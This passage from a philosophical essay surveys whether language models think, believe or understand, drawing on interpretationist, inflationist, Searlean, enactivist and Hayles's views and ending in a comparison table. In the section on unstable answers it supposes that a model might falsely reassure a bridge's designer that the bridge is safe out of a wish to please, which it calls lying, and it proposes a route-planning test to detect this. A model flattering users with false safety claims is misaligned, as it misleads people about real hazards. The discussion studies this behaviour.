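| Training on human ratings | Low scores stop a model from replying "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
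| Changing a setting, such as how randomly the software picks tokens | A model that always answered "France" begins to vary its wording | Not aimed at any particular transition |
| Chatting | A user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a reason that the model can act on |

They admit that chatting is the hard case. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9, which looks more like applying the rule y = 2x + 1 than like association. They answer that a thinker has to believe a reason in order to act on it. A model's standing beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, and chatting doesn't change the weights. So a user's correction can't become one of the model's beliefs, and the model can't act on it as a reason.

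This overlooks beliefs that last only as long as a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (circulated in 2024, published in *Philosophy of AI* in 2026) distinguishes lasting representations in a model's weights from temporary ones in its activations. The temporary ones can change in response to evidence in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-2 learned from examples in its prompt much as an ideal statistical reasoner would. A person with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes, but can still change her mind during it because someone gave her a good reason.

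The addition network from the experiments on understanding poses a more basic problem for the test of Gottlieb and colleagues. Ordinary training produced everything the network could do, and more training was the way to change it, so by the test its sums should count as associative. But the network worked them out by a general rule. How a transition can be changed is therefore a poor guide to how it works.

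Millière and Buckner describe another network that learned a general rule. Researchers trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable takes its value from another, such as a = 7, b = a, c = b, and asked it for the value of c. At first the network used shallow tricks that depended on the particular content, but it later learned to follow the chain for any names and values. Gottlieb and colleagues cite earlier evidence that transformers do not handle variables this way. The later result shows that transformers can learn to do so when the task requires it, but not that a language model trained on ordinary text does.

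Gottlieb and colleagues argue that models would be thinking even if they only associate, because people say "that made me think of lawyers" when one idea merely calls up another. P3 would then be false of any system whose states were about the world and activated one another through learned links. They assume for the sake of argument that models' states are about the world, so their view gives a sceptic no reason to accept that models think, but it does remove one reason for denying it.

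### Beliefs and unstable answers

A belief must guide action as well as follow from other states. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Someone who wants to stay dry and believes it will rain takes an umbrella. A model could therefore represent rain without believing anything about it. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

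Some of their evidence about action comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers as proposer if it had played responder first. This is consistent with the model having learned what it is like to receive a bad offer, but the earlier round was also part of the text it was continuing.

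Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and software tools, are a better case. They break a large task into parts, write and test code, and revise the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the test to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein describe three complications: the user sets the agent's goal, each session starts from a blank slate, and several layers of training and instruction pull the agent's behaviour in different directions. The first seems the least serious, since an employee's goals at work also come from someone else. Millière and Buckner report, however, that Patrick Butlin reserves "desire" for goals that a system has learned to fit together and reasons from, which most such agents lack.

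Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. A small change of wording can make a model behave very differently. For example, a model might tell one user that a certain bridge is unsafe for lorries, then tell another user, who mentions having designed the bridge, that it is safe. One explanation is that the model has no belief about the bridge. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two others. Each conversation might produce a separate, short-lived agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one lasting belief and a lasting goal of pleasing people, in which case the second answer was a lie.

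Any inconsistency could be explained as lying, so that explanation needs independent support. Since belief is connected with action, researchers could test it by asking the model, in both conversations, to plan a route for a heavy lorry. If the model avoided the bridge each time, a lasting belief and a wish to flatter would explain its behaviour well. If it used the bridge only after talking to the designer, two short-lived agents, or no belief at all, would be a better explanation. Truth probes might one day help too, but the existing ones are too unreliable.

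It is harder still to measure how confident a model is. According to Millière and Buckner, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street find fault with all the main methods. A model's answer when asked how sure it is depends partly on chance, and the result of comparing repeated answers depends on the software's settings. Token probabilities don't solve the problem either. A model might continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 60 per cent of the time and with "the" or "located" most of the rest. Those figures reflect the different ways of finishing the sentence, not how sure the model is about the capital.

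### Answering a question and playing a part

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025), as Millière and Buckner summarise it, starts from the observation that users constantly say, and mean literally, that a chatbot answered their question. People are good at recognising answers, so this is strong initial evidence that it did. Answering a question requires beliefs about its subject and an intention to reply, so anyone who accepts that the chatbot answered should also accept that it has such beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness aside.

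The argument is weakest where it moves from a verb such as "asks" to everything that usually goes with asking. A ticket machine asks for your destination and tells you the fare, but no one infers that it is curious about your journey. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a chatbot, unlike a ticket machine, handles follow-up questions, objections and changes of subject. That is a good reply, but it relies on the range of things the chatbot can do as evidence, and unstable answers weaken that evidence.

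Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offer another explanation of instability in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They describe a chatbot as playing a character, one of many that the underlying model can play. The conversation so far narrows down which characters would fit, but usually leaves more than one. Their best-known illustration is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers yes-or-no questions about it and finally names something that fits all the answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, whereas a person who really had thought of an object would name the same one.

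On this view, "the chatbot believes that the bridge is safe" is like "Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer". It is true of the character and lets us predict what he will say next, but it is not evidence of what the actor believes. The account explains why a model can sound sincere in two incompatible roles, but it does not settle what the model itself needs to play them. To play a well-informed engineer, a model must get facts about bridges right, which requires internal states that carry those facts.

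Claude's planned rhyme showed that a model can commit to one option in advance. In twenty questions, researchers could likewise look for a feature that represents one particular object, is active before the first question, and affects every answer. If they found one, the chatbot's claim that it had thought of something would have been true.

### Modest inflationism

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a position they call modest inflationism. They think people may ascribe some mental states to language models but should be much more careful about others. Belief, desire and knowledge are undemanding on some respectable theories. According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, believing something means having an internal state with that content and the causal role that beliefs ordinarily play. Other capacities, such as moral agency and rational deliberation, seem to require a much more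 integrated mind.

They give ordinary usage some weight, though less than Cappelen and Dever do, and treat it as a starting point that science can correct. People thought kelp was a plant until biologists showed that it isn't, but the ordinary idea of a plant still helped biologists pick out the group they were trying to define. If people readily speak of what a chatbot believes, a theory of belief that rules this out needs to explain why they are wrong. One such explanation is that people credit things with minds too easily, as they did with ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s.

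Grzankowski and colleagues argue that even if Fodor's theory is false of human beliefs, which might involve self-awareness or feeling, it could still describe a simpler kind of state that is real and mental, which they call an F-belief. To critics who say this makes their claim true by inventing a word for whatever models have, they reply that the theory's conditions are not arbitrary, and that researchers can find out whether a state has the required content and causal role.

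This is a fair defence, but it makes the position depend on how demanding the causal role of a belief is. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. A chess computer has beliefs under a very undemanding theory, but hardly any machine could have them under a theory so demanding that a state is a belief only if evidence against it causes discomfort, as it typically does in people. Claude's internal state for Texas has some of the role of a belief, since it leads to the right conclusion about the capital. It would have more of that role if it also affected how Claude planned a journey or corrected someone else's mistake.

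### Cognition that needs no interpreter

A sceptic can accept all these descriptions and still say that the beliefs exist only in the user's interpretation. Cognition is inherent if a system has it whether or not anyone interprets what the system does. In the example of P and Q, the same operation could mean "and" or "or". A device that only combined those symbols would not have a logical thought of its own, because nothing about the device determines which of the two meanings the thought would have.

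Interpretationists can accept that minds exist when nobody is observing them. Beliefs could be the best explanation of an animal's behavior even if nobody has ever seen the animal. So cognition can be inherent on their theory too.

John Searle made a related distinction between original and derived content. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, while the shopper's thought of milk needs no one else to give it meaning. Searle held that everything in a computer has only derived content, like the word on the list. The words a model writes may well have only derived content too, as the library view of language models implies. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that these words lack even literal meaning, because literal meaning requires intentions that models cannot plausibly have. Neither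 view of a model's words settles whether its internal states have content of their own.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made original, or underived, content part of what they call the mark of the cognitive, which separates cognition from everything else. They were arguing against Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who had claimed that a notebook could be part of the mind of a man with a failing memory. Adams and Aizawa replied that the notes mean something only by convention, whereas cognitive processes operate on states with original content and do so by mechanisms of the right kind. For language models, the first requirement seems to exclude any state that owes its content to the people who wrote the training text.

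Daniel Dennett denied that the content of human thought is original in any deeper sense. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) he imagines a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. If someone moves it to Panama, where a local coin sets off the same mechanism, its "coin accepted" state comes to be about the local coin, because its new owners use it to detect that coin. He then imagines someone who builds a robot to protect their capsule while they lie frozen for centuries. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans its builder never thought of, but its purposes all derive from the builder's wish to survive. Dennett argues that if the robot's states have only derived content, so do ours, because natural selection shaped us to carry our genes into the future.

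Searle's followers can reply that natural selection has no purposes, so it can't give us any in the way that an owner gives a drinks machine its purpose. The cases do differ, but the difference also matters for language models, because nobody assigned meanings to Othello-GPT's activations. Training formed them, and the network was using them before researchers worked out what they recorded, so they don't depend on an interpreter in the way that a shopping list does.

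A network's content is not necessarily derived just because people chose its task. People also bred sheepdogs for a task, but when a sheepdog keeps track of a stray ewe, its internal record of where she is doesn't get its content from the breeder. The same could be true of a network, if a history of training can fix content at all. The requirement that the mechanisms be of the right kind is harder to apply, since there is no agreed list of them, and a list based only on human brains would exclude machines from the start.

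### Something at stake

Enactivists regard cognition as something that living beings do with their bodies in their surroundings, so they hold that training can't give it to an AI system. A bacterium dies unless it keeps taking in energy and rebuilding itself, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks. On this view, things mean something only to a being that has something to lose. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger doesn't qualify, because it neither makes nor repairs itself.

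Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson apply a view of this kind in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), a reply to Yildirim and Paul, whose definition of a world model Millière and Buckner build on. They object to treating a language model as an agent that knows things when it is a model that people use. Similarly, when a weather model forecasts a storm, the forecaster is the one who knows that it is coming. They also deny that being able to predict could amount to understanding causes.

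Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann make a similar case about language in *Large models of what?* (2024). They argue that language is an activity, so no collection of text could capture all of it. They also argue that it depends on having a body, taking part with others and being at risk, all of which models lack. One of their examples is the coded language people use online to get past moderation software. A well-known case is "unalive" for "kill". People invent such words because they have something to lose if they are blocked, while a model can learn the words from text without ever having needed to invent them.

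The usual objection is that this settles the matter by definition. If "cognition" means part of what a living body does to stay alive, no experiment on a language model could count as evidence of it. Grzankowski and colleagues make a related point about arguments that models lack mental states because they have no body. Anyone who claims that a mind needs a body has to show that it does, and researchers disagree about whether even consciousness requires one.

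Enactivists can answer that their opponents also start from a definition, since defining cognition as information processing leaves out stakes from the beginning. The dispute becomes easier to settle if enactivists claim that having something at stake explains a particular ability, because that claim, unlike a definition, can be tested. They might say that only a being with needs can tell which of countless facts matter in a new situation. Coding agents that find the relevant file among thousands would then count against this claim, while agents that waste time on trivial details would support it.

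### Hayles's broad definition

In *Modes of Cognition*, the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles defines cognition very differently, as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". She also requires a cognitive system to sense its surroundings, interpret what it senses, respond flexibly, anticipate and learn. She reserves "thinking" for conscious, abstract thought such as proving theorems, so on her terms something can cognise without thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues, by contrast, assume that thinking itself can be unconscious.

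Hayles counts plants as cognitive. When researchers repeatedly dropped *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when disturbed, the plants stopped folding them. Plants in dim light, where folding does more harm because it reduces the light they absorb, learned faster. After a month without drops, the plants still did not fold their leaves when dropped. Hayles also cites an experiment in which pea plants seemed to learn to associate a fan's breeze with light. Another researcher could not reproduce that result, and the original team attributed the failure to a difference in lighting.

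Hayles's example of something that falls short of cognition is a frog without a brain. In 1853, Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put paper soaked in acid on their bellies. A frog still wiped at the spot with one leg, and if he cut that leg off, it used the other. Hayles calls this an automatic reaction, with no flexibility, anticipation or learning. But switching legs looks at least slightly flexible, so her boundary may be less sharp than she suggests.

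Hayles concludes that language models are cognitive systems, but she has to modify her requirements to include them. Models do not sense the server rooms that house them, so she says they sense a "conceptual" environment that they have built from human writing. Anyone persuaded by the octopus thought experiment or by the enactivists will object that this assumes what is in dispute. Some of her evidence is also weak. She treats the fact that a model may respond differently to the same prompt as a sign of flexibility, but chance alone can produce different responses. Sensitivity to context, which she also mentions, is much better evidence. For anticipation, she relies on theory of mind, where the experiments are disputed, although evidence that models plan rhymes would have supported her claim. Models learn mostly in training, and afterwards only within a conversation unless developers train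 them again.

Her definition has the advantage that it doesn't take human beings as the standard. Its cost is that "models have cognition" becomes a much smaller claim, since a mimosa has it too. Someone who accepts Hayles's conclusion and someone who accepts that of Goddu, Noë and Thompson could agree about everything a language model does. The verdicts below therefore differ partly because the definitions ask for different things:

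| Definition | What it requires | Do current models meet it? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational thought (Stoljar and Zhang) | Mostly correct inferences from the thinker's evidence | Disputed, because it is unclear whether their evidence is only about tokens | Tests in which the facts and the most common wording lead to different conclusions |
| Associative thought (Gottlieb and colleagues) | States about the world that activate one another | Probably, if their states are about the world | Evidence that those states follow only how people write |
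| Formal inference (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | A built-in rule that operates on language-like states, whatever their subject | Some small networks come close, but the evidence on large models is mixed | A rule in a large model that works on unfamiliar subjects, and evidence about the structure of the states it uses |
| Belief as the best explanation of behaviour (interpretationists) | Actions that beliefs and desires explain well | Partly, since long tasks fit but answers shift with the wording | Whether a model acts on the same belief in different conversations |
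| F-belief (Grzankowski and colleagues) | An internal state with the content and causal role of a belief | Perhaps in small areas, such as states and their capitals | A state that guides many kinds of action and changes with the evidence |
| Mark of the cognitive (Adams and Aizawa) | Underived content and mechanisms of the right kind | Disputed, because it depends on whether training can fix content | An agreed theory of content, and a list of mechanisms not drawn only from brains |
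| Enactive cognition (Goddu, Noë and Thompson; Birhane and McGann) | A living body with something at stake | No | A machine that maintains itself, or proof that the abilities in question don't need stakes |
| Broad cognition (Hayles) | Sensing, interpreting, flexible response, anticipation and learning | Yes, if text counts as surroundings that a model can sense | Evidence that a model's apparent flexibility comes from fixed responses or chance |
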